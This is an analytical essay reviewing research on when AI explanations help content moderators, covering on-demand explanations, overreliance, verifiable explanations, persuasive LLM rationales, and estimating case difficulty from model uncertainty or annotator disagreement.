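A system can let reviewers open an explanation when they want one, instead of having software choose the hard cases. Whether an explanation appears then depends on whether that reviewer is unsure about that post, which no classifier can measure directly.

The Snapchat survey suggests that moderators already work this way. Twenty of the 25 said they looked at the policy rule only when in doubt. But the rule was always on screen, so the survey relies on their memory of where they looked, which can be unreliable. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward and found no correlation between how useful the doctors said each type of explanation was and how much they had looked at it.

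Even if the moderators remembered correctly and most of them did consult the policy rule when they felt they needed help, the rule was poorly suited to their doubts. They said that in their regular work they were most often unsure because of slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context, and a paragraph defining hate speech doesn't help with any of these. That may be why the rule made no difference to accuracy.

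*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on AI help that people must ask for. In it, 199 crowdworkers looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, making their own choice, or waiting 30 seconds.

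When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time with the immediate displays and 48% with the three designs that held the advice back. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions (56% and 57%), so the designs that held the advice back must have lost some of the benefit of correct advice. These figures are averages over all three designs, which didn't differ significantly, so the effect can't be attributed to the button alone. The button also hid both the AI's suggestion and its reasons, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking before seeing a verdict. Moderators working through a queue of flagged posts have already seen a verdict, so they might not get that part of the benefit.

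In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), people who saw the first page of an explanation automatically paid it about as much attention as people who had chosen to open it. This gives some reason to doubt Buçinca and colleagues' expectation that people would engage more with an explanation they had asked for.

Putting explanations behind a button doesn't necessarily save time either. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) had 44 people use a simulated smartwatch and accept or dismiss suggestions from GPT-4, such as opening a certain playlist. Each explanation was a list of four short items with icons. One version always showed it. Another showed it automatically when the system's confidence was low, and otherwise only when the person pressed a button.

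The permanent list added 1.93 seconds over showing no explanation, and the version with the trigger added 2.75 seconds. The difference between them may be due to chance, but hiding half of the explanations clearly did not save much time. Thirty people complained about the extra effort the interface took. If an explanation takes two seconds to read, deciding whether to open it can easily take as long. It seems better to leave such a short explanation on the screen, as Snapchat did with its policy rule, and let reviewers skip it. A button makes more sense when the explanation is a paragraph of reasoning.

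People do skip explanations, and they seem to have sensible reasons. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction.

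The instruction happened to be in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across all the tasks, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't, and they spent longer on it when their first choice had been slow. Attention therefore worked somewhat like a difficulty trigger, increasing when people disagreed with the AI or hesitated. Skipping did little visible harm. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than twenty, probably because the quick choices were about easier students.

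Some people use a request button less selectively. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people could ask for AI advice on each of four events. They asked 81% of the time. 126 of them asked on all four events and 16 never asked, so those 142 people's requests didn't separate hard events from easy ones. The radiology residents in *Upskilling or deskilling?* were more selective, requesting AI support on 70% of chest X-rays and less often on the most severe cases. Their error rates with and without AI support didn't differ significantly, though the sample was small.

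### Reviewers who are sure and wrong

Even a good explanation behind a button won't help a moderator who mistakes the eharmony joke about Alabama for a dull remark about two websites, because that moderator has no doubts and so no reason to open it.

Research on information-seeking suggests that this problem is general. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, people judging colours could choose to look again before answering. Low confidence predicted that choice, while accuracy had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for confidence. Confidence is a reasonable guide on simple visual tasks, where it usually matches accuracy, but a poor one on political material. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review, describes an experiment in which French participants judged whether news headlines were true. Their confidence was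 only weakly related to their accuracy, but it still governed whether they would pay a small fee to check. Judging hate speech is probably more like judging those headlines than judging colours.

A little knowledge can make things worse by discouraging people from seeking more. In the diagnosis tasks of *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people who had received a small amount of information about the diseases asked for more about 15 percentage points less often than people who had received none. A moderator who half-knows a piece of slang may likewise be less likely to ask about it than one who doesn't know it at all.

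The formula for D can show how much this matters. As before, e is the reviewer's error rate without the explanation, and r and s are the chances that it corrects a wrong decision or spoils a right one. Let q be the chance that a reviewer who would otherwise be wrong opens the explanation, and p the chance that one who would be right opens it. Then

D = e × q × r − (1 − e) × p × s.

For the earlier hard post, where e is 40%, r is 30% and s is 5%, showing the explanation to everyone gains 9 points. If reviewers open it on half of the posts they would get wrong and 30% of those they would get right, they open it 38% of the time and gain 5.1 points. Showing it at random 38% of the time would gain 3.4 points, so letting reviewers choose when to open it adds 1.7. But if they doubt only a tenth of their errors, the gain drops to 0.3 points. The button also limits the damage from bad explanations.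 With r at 10% and s at 20%, the loss is 8 points when everyone sees the explanation and 1.6 when reviewers open it at the first set of rates. These figures hold only if an explanation works equally well on reviewers who are in doubt and those who aren't.

Seeing the model's verdict can remove the doubt that would lead someone to check it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they asked for the advice or were shown it automatically. Moderators see the classifier's flag before they open anything, so a wrong flag could both mislead them and stop them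 from checking.

Trained people also skip checks that are one click away. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, had 56 medical students and doctors look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays with the help of AI advice. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card that told them where on the image to look and what to look for. When the advice was wrong, this group moved their eyes between the advice and the image more often than participants without the card (8.5 times per X-ray against 6.0). Even so, they accepted 31.0% of the wrong advice without zooming in, inspecting part of the image or opening the card, compared with 37.5% accepted without checks in the group that had no card.

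A system could reach some confident reviewers by letting them decide first and showing the explanation only if they disagree with the classifier. The moderator who approves the Alabama joke would then see why the classifier flagged it. Spillner and colleagues' results suggest that people pay attention at such moments but don't judge the explanations very well. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. If the classifier also misses the joke, there is no disagreement, so the explanation never appears.

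## Biographies and mazes: when a reviewer can check an explanation

An explanation can correct reviewers only if they can tell from it whether the classifier is right. A difficulty trigger assumes they can do this on hard cases. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with highlighted words and found nearly the opposite of *BiasX* (led by a different Zhang). Highlights made people less likely to accept a wrong prediction on easy decisions, but not on hard ones.

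### Fourteen biographies

The 200 participants, nearly all graduates, read short biographies from the web and chose each person's profession from a list of five: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They judged nine biographies without help, then 19 more with a simple word-counting classifier's prediction shown above the text. For 97 participants, the software also coloured the words that had counted most for and against the prediction.

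The results come from just 14 biographies, all of which the classifier got wrong. Each participant judged nine of these in the unaided round and the other five in the aided round, with a different random split for each person. The aided round also included 14 biographies that the classifier got right, to give it a believable accuracy of 74%. The researchers didn't analyse responses to these.

To score difficulty, Zhang and colleagues used the answers from the unaided round:

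d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most common answer. With five options, a is at least 0.2, so d is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. The highest score of the 14 was for the biography of a woman who founded a centre where she helps children with learning difficulties, partly through movement. The most common answer got 51.1% of the votes, so d = 1 − (0.511 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.61. The lowest score, 0.06, was for the biography of a woman who began her career at an elementary school and whom the classifier had labelled a professor.

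The score measures disagreement, whereas human difficulty is the chance of a wrong answer, so a biography that misled everybody in the same way would count as easy. In this set, though, people made more mistakes on the biographies with higher scores. The table shows this for easy (below 0.25), medium, and hard (above 0.5) biographies. The percentages are for a typical participant and are converted from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models.

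| | Easy (3 biographies) | Medium (8) | Hard (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no AI | 93% | 57% | 34% |
| Right answer, wrong prediction shown | 78% | 43% | 18% |
| Right answer, wrong prediction and highlights | 86% | 49% | 20% |
| Chose the AI's wrong answer, no AI | 4% | 26% | 51% |
| Chose it, prediction shown | 21% | 48% | 74% |
| Chose it, prediction and highlights | 13% | 43% | 77% |

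On easy biographies, the wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy by about 16 points, and highlights recovered 8 of them. The gain from highlights was 6 points on medium biographies and 2 on hard ones. A difficulty trigger requires D to rise with difficulty, but here D falls. The contrast is sharper as a share of the mistakes people made with the prediction alone. Highlights corrected a net 36% of those mistakes on easy biographies and 2% on hard ones.

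### How firm the result is

Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of highlights on agreement with the wrong prediction changed with difficulty (odds ratio 0.11, p = .039). The odds of accepting a wrong prediction rose with difficulty both with and without highlights, but the factor by which they rose between a difficulty score of 0 and a score of 1 was about nine times as large with highlights. The corresponding test for accuracy wasn't significant (p = .118), and neither were the comparisons within the easy, medium and hard groups.

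The first p-value is probably too low, because the statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between biographies, and difficulty is a property of the biography. There are only 14 biographies, so a few unusual ones could produce the trend, just as two film reviews distorted the fixed set in the experiment by Lai and colleagues.

The evidence that highlights hurt on hard decisions is even weaker. The model's two lines cross at a difficulty of about 0.5, and only three biographies are harder than that. The 3-point difference on those biographies comes from roughly 210 answers and could easily be due to chance.

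The hard group has another problem. The researchers wanted biographies on which unaided people would disagree with the AI, so that agreement would be a sign of overreliance, and they chose them with the help of 12 volunteers. But in the main experiment, about half of the unaided answers on the hard biographies matched the AI's wrong answer. Many people counted as overrelying on the AI would have made the same mistake without it. The comparison between the groups with and without highlights is still fair, since this applies to both. The shared mistakes do suggest why highlights failed. A person who already thinks the movement therapist is a psychologist will see nothing suspicious in the words that led the classifier to the same conclusion.

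Every analysed prediction was wrong, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much highlights would help in normal use. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, and highlights make no difference when it is right. The average gain is then 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points on easy items and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on hard ones. Highlights could therefore help slightly more on hard items overall, because those contain more errors to correct. Both gains are far below the 4.2 points a rationale needed in the earlier example with a dollar per correct decision. A platform might still want highlights because they cost less than rationales and sometimes save time, but these accuracy gains wouldn't be a reason to use them.

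Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations could be useful in easy, high-volume work. In unambiguous content moderation cases, for example, highlights might help a human supervisor notice the classifier's mistakes. This is awkward for the *BiasX* proposal, which would leave explanations out in those cases.

### Mazes

The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest the opposite. In five studies, a total of 731 people looked at a maze with four exits and decided which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

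The mazes in the first study had 10, 25 or 50 squares to a side. The line made no clear difference on the small and medium mazes. On the large ones it reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also made people more accurate. This broadly fits the researchers' trade-off theory, because following the line saves a lot of time on a large maze but hardly any on a small one.

The other studies changed the effort of checking or the reward for it. When the explanation gave the same route in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. The words contained all the information in the line, but people had to trace every step on the maze to use them. Another version turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw it, all on large mazes, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising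 the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. People could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for one that also had an explanation, and the software adjusted the lower offer until they were indifferent between the two. They gave up about 17 more credits for the line on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for the written route. The credits were worth a tenth of a cent or less, so the sums were very small, but the differences are in the direction the theory predicts.

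This is good evidence for explaining hard cases when a bad explanation has a visible flaw. The researchers ensured this by drawing every wrong route through a wall. A language model's rationale for a wrong verdict on a comment has no flaw of this kind. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to toxicity, where there may be no correct answer, or to ordinary classifier highlights, which give only part of the reason for a prediction.

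### Laborious cases and ambiguous ones

The two sets of experiments disagree less than they seem to, because "hard" means something different in each. A large maze takes a lot of work, but it has one right answer that anyone with enough patience will find. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it is ambiguous, so spending more time on it doesn't help. One of the 14 biographies describes a professor emerita of psychology and computer science at Rutgers who left "to teach dharma full-time". The official answer is "teacher" and the classifier predicted "psychologist", but "professor" looks at least as good as either. A reviewer can't tell which of them is right from seeing the word "psychology" coloured.

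Moderators get both kinds of case. If a classifier flags a two-hour transcript because of one threat, finding the threat takes a lot of work, and a highlight that leads straight to it helps in the same way as the line through the maze. If it flags "He's one of those people", the moderator can read the whole post in a second or two and be no closer to a decision, and highlighting "those people" doesn't help.

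Using reviewer disagreement as the trigger for explanations mostly selects ambiguous items, the kind on which highlights helped people least in the biography experiment. So does using a toxicity score near 0.5, when the score predicts how many raters would object. To select laborious items, a platform might do better to use the length of the text or the time reviewers usually take.

### What counts as checking

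Both results fit Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to check the answer. They argue that for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes how the model reached the answer.

They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is a proposed solution that is quick to check even when the problem takes an enormous amount of work to solve. One such problem is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. The time needed to find a colouring may grow exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. A path through a maze is also a certificate.

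Sometimes a reviewer can use an explanation to confirm an answer but not to refute it. A valid path proves that an exit can be reached, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it can't, because another route may exist. Similarly, if the highlighted sentence in the flagged transcript is a threat, the moderator can act on it. If the sentence is harmless, the other two hours might still contain a threat, and the moderator has to read on or risk missing it.

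What counts as a sufficient explanation also depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and a person who must say which is closest. They expect that drawing only the path to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, since the person still has to find the other two paths to compare them. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help. In moderation, "does this break the rule on threats?" is like the first maze, and "which of these five rules does it break?" is like the second.

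Most classifier explanations fail this test, in their view, because a model can make a bad decision for a credible reason. A reviewer also needs some knowledge to check an explanation, such as knowing that walls are impassable to check a path through a maze, or knowing a slur to check a claim that a post contains it.

Fok and Weld use a small calculation to show when verification helps. Suppose an AI identifies pictures correctly only 10% of the time, but a person can always tell from its explanations whether it is right. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, accepts the correct answers and works out the rest, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, reaches 55%. In general, if the AI's errors and the person's are unrelated, the gain over working alone is m × e, where m is the chance that the AI is right and e is the person's error rate, as before.

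This formula is the best theoretical argument for a difficulty trigger. On an easy post, with m at 98% and e at 3%, perfect checking adds less than 3 points. On a hard one, with m at 60% and e at 50%, it adds 30. So if reviewers could check every explanation equally well, explanations should be shown on the hard cases. The biographies show how this fails when the cases people can't answer are also the ones where they can't check the explanation.

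To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and mark which explanations allowed verification. Five did, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Among the other 24, which include the toxicity highlights of Carton and colleagues, no explanation clearly produced such a result. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known, so it isn't an independent test. Beating both the person and the AI is also a stricter standard than a moderation team needs, since an explanation can raise reviewers' accuracy by several points and still fail it.

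### Written explanations from language models

These experiments used highlights or drawn paths, but language models now write their reasons in fluent sentences. Two papers from 2026 test whether the written form makes a difference.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles with verbal ones. Each visual puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the task is to pick the panel that completes the pattern. Among 100 students, those without help got only 24.6% of the visual puzzles right, so a rule that shows explanations only on hard puzzles would have shown one on nearly all of them. The AI was right on six out of ten. Seeing its answer, alone or with other information, raised accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not significantly improve accuracy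 over showing the answer alone.

In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy at 48.8% but made them more confident.

The verbal puzzles came from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and written explanations worked very well on them. Eighty students each answered ten questions with an AI that was again right on six.

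| Display | Accuracy | Accepted correct answers | Corrected AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made people more willing to accept its right answers and better at catching its wrong ones. The people who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

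The difference between the LSAT questions and the visual puzzles resembles the one between the drawn line and the written route. An LSAT question is laborious and written in words, so a reader can check a sentence of explanation directly against the argument. When a sentence describes rotating shapes, the reader first has to turn it back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues also suggest this reason, but they add that the two tasks differed in the model and in the quality of the explanations.

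The prompt for the LSAT explanations may matter as much. It had ChatGPT-5 write a sentence or two on every answer option, including the ones it rejected, which is much like drawing the path to all three exits in a maze. If the AI recommends option B, a reader can still see what it wrote about C and find that C sounds better. If this is what helped, we shouldn't expect a gain of 24 points from a moderation tool that explains only its own verdict.

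*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used tasks where no explanation could prove which answer was right. Its 320 participants read a short table of facts, such as age, education and study time, and judged either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. These facts don't determine the outcome, so a student who looks certain to pass may have failed. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Others also saw a written reason, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to make neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

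None of the explanations changed accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, most clearly with the neutral ones. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. With the prediction alone, people were fairly good at sensing when it was wrong, and the explanations made them worse at this. The extremely persuasive reasons also slowed people down. Every type of explanation took more time than was recorded, because the text appeared word by word and timing started only when it was complete.

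GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer ones, compared the texts and predictions, and didn't expect different results. That seems right for this task, since a model that writes better still can't supply facts that the table leaves out.

A third paper concerns a task where the answer exists but people can't see it. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. With the text alone they were right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. Five ordinary kinds of explanation raised accuracy on human-written texts from 55.0% to about 60% or slightly more, but none raised it above 50% on AI-written ones. A language model that read explanations of this sort in the participants' place was right 76.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that the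 model can already recognize AI-written text. It might have done as well without the explanations, but the gap between the model and the participants is consistent with the biography paper's title.

### Explanations that add knowledge

The best reply on behalf of *BiasX* is that its explanations gave reviewers a different kind of information from highlights. Highlights show which words the classifier used, all of which the reviewer has already read. The expert explanations told many reviewers something they hadn't known or noticed, and those were the explanations that helped on hard posts.

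The joke about Alabama, eharmony and ancestry shows the difference. Highlighting "eharmony" and "ancestry" wouldn't help a moderator who didn't get the joke. A sentence that spells out the joke would, and it fits the post so well that most readers will see at once that it is right. Like the path through a large maze, the meaning is easy to check even though it was hard to find. On this reading, the hard toxic posts in *BiasX* were hard mainly because readers missed an allusion, which an explanation can point out, so the paper doesn't contradict Fok and Weld.

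Zhang and colleagues propose that on difficult decisions a system should offer information from the relevant field, such as medical literature for a doctor, instead of describing the model's inner workings. A system can do this without giving a verdict. They also cite an earlier experiment in which explanations of a model's inner workings improved participants' reliance on the model for a task they knew something about, but not for one they knew less about.

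The reply covers posts that are hard because the reviewer lacks a fact, but not those that are hard because informed people disagree. For example, a background sentence won't settle whether the professor who teaches dharma is a teacher. The political divide among the *BiasX* reviewers suggests that some of its posts were hard partly because of such disagreement.

It also depends on whether the added fact can be checked. Readers can check the Alabama explanation themselves because they can see the joke. If the rationale is that a certain number is a neo-Nazi code, a moderator who doesn't know the code can only believe it or look it up. The model may be wrong, and GPT-3.5 was wrong most often on hard posts. For claims like that, the system would have to show a source with the sentence, and the time spent reading the source would count towards t.

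A direct test would sort posts by difficulty and give one group of reviewers highlights, another a sentence of background, and a third only the classifier's score. *BiasX* had no highlights or score, and the biography experiment had no background sentences. Until someone runs this comparison, the safest reading is that a trigger should depend on both whether the reviewer is likely to get the post wrong and whether the explanation contains something the reviewer can use to notice the mistake.

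## Estimating difficulty: toxic comments sorted by model uncertainty

*BiasX* used known labels to find its hard posts. Posts in a live moderation queue have no labels yet, so a trigger has to estimate how hard each one is before anyone judges it. The easiest estimate to get is the classifier's own uncertainty, which *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested on toxic comments. The paper used uncertainty to decide which comments a moderator should see, not which ones to explain, but both uses require spotting the classifier's likely mistakes.

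### Choosing comments for a moderator

Suppose a site gets more comments than its moderators can read. A classifier scores every comment, the moderators decide a fixed share of them, and the classifier's verdict stands for the rest. A common rule is to send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with sending the most uncertain ones, using the formula

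u = p × (1 − p),

where p is the classifier's probability that the comment is toxic. The uncertainty u peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and drops to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. A comment with a score of 0.95 therefore goes near the front of the queue under the first rule and near the back under the second.

Their main measures describe the classifier and the moderators as a team. Let A be the classifier's accuracy alone and k the share of comments that moderators review. Review efficiency, R, is the share of those reviewed comments that the classifier had got wrong. Then

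collaborative accuracy = A + k × R.

This holds because a comment ends up with the right verdict if the classifier was right or a moderator corrected it, and k × R is the share of comments that moderators correct. Suppose the classifier gets 920 of 1,000 comments right, and moderators review 100 of the 1,000 and find 40 mistakes. Collaborative accuracy is then 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 96%. The moderators have caught half of the classifier's 80 mistakes, a share that Kivlichan and colleagues call review effectiveness.

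The researchers trained versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, but only 2.5% of the news comments were. Accuracy is a poor guide when toxic comments are this rare. The ordinary classifier was right on 96.3% of the news comments, but calling them all harmless would have been right on 97.5%. The researchers therefore relied mainly on how well the team's final scores separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

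By that standard, sending reviewers the comments the model was uncertain about worked better than sending them the ones it rated as likely toxic. On the Wikipedia comments, changing this selection rule helped more than any change of model, at every review share tested between 0.1% and 20%. The reported gain in review efficiency was more than 30 percentage points.

The uncertainty rule's advantage shrinks as moderators review more comments. If we count only the mistakes moderators caught, the toxicity rule overtook the uncertainty rule once they reviewed about 15% of the Wikipedia comments or 2% of the news comments. Kivlichan and colleagues think this is because the classifier produced more false positives than false negatives, so moderators who worked down from the highest toxicity scores eventually reached a lot of errors.

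The moderator in these tests was a simulation that always gave the right answer. Real moderators make mistakes, and the gain from review depends on how much more accurate they are than the classifier on the comments they review. In the invented example, the classifier was right on 60 of the 100 reviewed comments. A perfect moderator would add 40 correct decisions, and one who is right on 80 comments would add 20. A moderator who is right on 50 would leave the site with 10 fewer correct decisions than if no one had reviewed the comments. Explanations would be most useful if the comments the classifier is uncertain about are also hard for the moderator, but the simulation can't show whether they are.

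### Six ways to estimate difficulty

The estimates differ in whether they measure human difficulty or model uncertainty, and some of them need information that a new post doesn't have.

| Estimate | What it measures | What it needs | Works before the label is known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier's probabilities | Model uncertainty | Only the classifier | Yes |
| Disagreement among several models | Model uncertainty | Several trained models, or repeated runs of one | Yes |
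| Disagreement among past annotators | Human difficulty, roughly | Several people's labels for each post | Only if a model learns to predict it |
| A model trained on reviewers' errors | Human difficulty | Past unaided decisions and the right answers | Yes, after training |
| A language model's guess at how hard people will find the post | Human difficulty | A prompt | Yes |
| Training dynamics or usable information | Difficulty for the model | The correct label | No |

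### The classifier's own probabilities

A classifier that chooses among several labels gives each one a probability, and three common methods turn these probabilities into a single uncertainty score. The simplest uses the top probability, where a lower value means more uncertainty. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and a smaller gap means more uncertainty. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the labels. With four labels, it ranges from 0 bits, when one label has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely.

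These can disagree about which post is harder. Here are two invented posts with the four labels from *BiasX*.

| | Allow | Lenient | Moderate | Block | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.28 bits |
| Post B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.92 bits |

Post A is more uncertain by the margin, and post B is more uncertain by the other two measures. A moderation team would probably prefer to explain post B, because the classifier gives it a 40% chance of being toxic, whereas the uncertainty about post A is only between two non-toxic labels. With just two labels, the choice of measure doesn't matter, because all three measures and p × (1 − p) rank posts in the same order.

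Sorting comments by uncertainty is quite informative about where the classifier makes mistakes. Kivlichan and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen comment that the classifier got wrong had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen one it got right. For the ordinary classifier, this was 92.3% of the time on Wikipedia comments and 94.1% on news comments. Errors are rare, though, so a trigger based on uncertainty would still flag many comments that the classifier had judged correctly. Averaged over different cut-offs, only about 36% of the flagged news comments would be errors.

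### Disagreement among models

A second approach is to train several copies of the classifier from different random starting points and check whether their predictions match. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that takes less computation, runs one classifier several times with random parts of it switched off.

This can separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single score mixes together. Suppose five models all give a post a probability of 0.5. They agree that it could go either way, perhaps because raters disagreed about similar posts in the training data. Now suppose they give another post 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.50. The average is again 0.5, but here the models disagree with each other, perhaps because the post contains new slang that the training data didn't cover. Kivlichan and colleagues call the first kind data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty, a narrower use of that term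 than the one here. For any set of models,

uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty + variance between models.

For the first post, this is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and for the second, it is 0.25 = 0.105 + 0.145. The first term is probably the better clue to human difficulty, because it reflects disagreement among the raters. More training data should shrink the second term but not the first.

Kivlichan and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities and then applied p × (1 − p), so their score combines the two terms. Using ten models instead of one barely improved it. On Wikipedia comments, an error had higher uncertainty than a correct prediction 92.5% of the time with ten models, 92.8% with dropout and 92.3% with one ordinary classifier. A platform that only wants to find likely errors can therefore use the single classifier and avoid most of the computation.

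None of these scores uses any information about the reviewer, and a case can be hard for the model without being hard for people, or the reverse. For an experiment on predicting people's salaries, Papantonis and Belle (2023, *Why not both?*) selected 14 cases for each combination of confident or unsure people and a confident or unsure model. These included 14 on which people were unsure and the model was confident, and 14 on which the reverse was true. A check with 15 people confirmed that their confidence differed between these two sets. Because Papantonis and Belle looked for such cases deliberately, their selection doesn't show how common they are.

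The link between what people find hard and what models find hard seems fairly weak in general. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models with people on the New York Times's Spelling Bee word puzzles. The correlation between how hard people found an item and how often a model missed it was between 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match.

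### Disagreement among people

If several people have labelled the same post, their disagreement is direct evidence of how people respond to it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that offensive-language posts with low agreement were still useful for training classifiers, so the labels weren't purely random. Disagreement is often the closest thing a platform has to a record of error, though the two aren't the same.

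A new post has no past labels, so a model has to predict how much people would disagree about it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this, on hate speech among other tasks. One was to train small language models on thousands of posts with repeated human labels, and the other was to ask large language models what share of people would call a post hateful. On 1,000 posts from the social network Gab, predictions from the better of the trained models had a correlation of 0.554 with the actual disagreement, compared with 0.461 for the best large model. Squared, these correlations show that the models accounted for about 31% and 21% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remained unpredicted.

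The large models did better on the most divisive posts, where at least two people had opposed the majority. The best of them misjudged the share of people calling a post hateful by 17 percentage points on average, compared with about 25 for the trained models. A platform could use the trained model to find disputed posts, but shouldn't treat its estimate of the split as accurate.

Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, did worse than ordinary models on divisive posts. Ni and colleagues examined 40 examples where DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning focused on the written guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. This approach may work for finding the official answer, but it is poorly suited to predicting when moderators will disagree.

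Ni and colleagues also explain why good calibration doesn't help here. Suppose 60% of people call a post hateful and 40% don't. A model that gives the majority answer with 100% confidence has no calibration error, because that answer counts as correct, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree.

### Predicting reviewers' mistakes

A model can also learn to predict the reviewer's error rate e directly. The platform would collect posts that reviewers had decided without explanations, find out which decisions were wrong, and train a model to predict errors from the text and the classifier's score. This comes closest to what a difficulty trigger needs, but the records are hard to get. If the platform checks only the decisions that users appeal, mistakes that nobody appeals will look like correct decisions. Once the trigger is running, reviewers see explanations on the posts it flags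 as hard, so the platform stops collecting unaided decisions on those posts. To keep collecting them, it would have to withhold the explanation on a random few of those posts.

Exam questions give a rough idea of how well this could work, because students' answers show how hard each question is. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 1,000 questions from a reading and writing test for college admission, each labelled easy, medium or hard. On 217 other questions, the most accurate model chose the right level 63% of the time, and a simple statistical model that used counts of linguistic features did so 60% of the time.

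They also scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and where confusing easy with hard counts four times as much as being off by one level. The best trained model scored 0.625. GPT-4.1 did best among the language models they only prompted, but it scored 0.578 only at its most favourable setting and 0.447 at the default.

### Asking a language model how hard people will find it

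Asking a language model how uncertain it is requires no training data, so it is an attractive option for a new policy or a small site. But several recent tests suggest that language models are poor at judging their own uncertainty, and that newer models can be worse.

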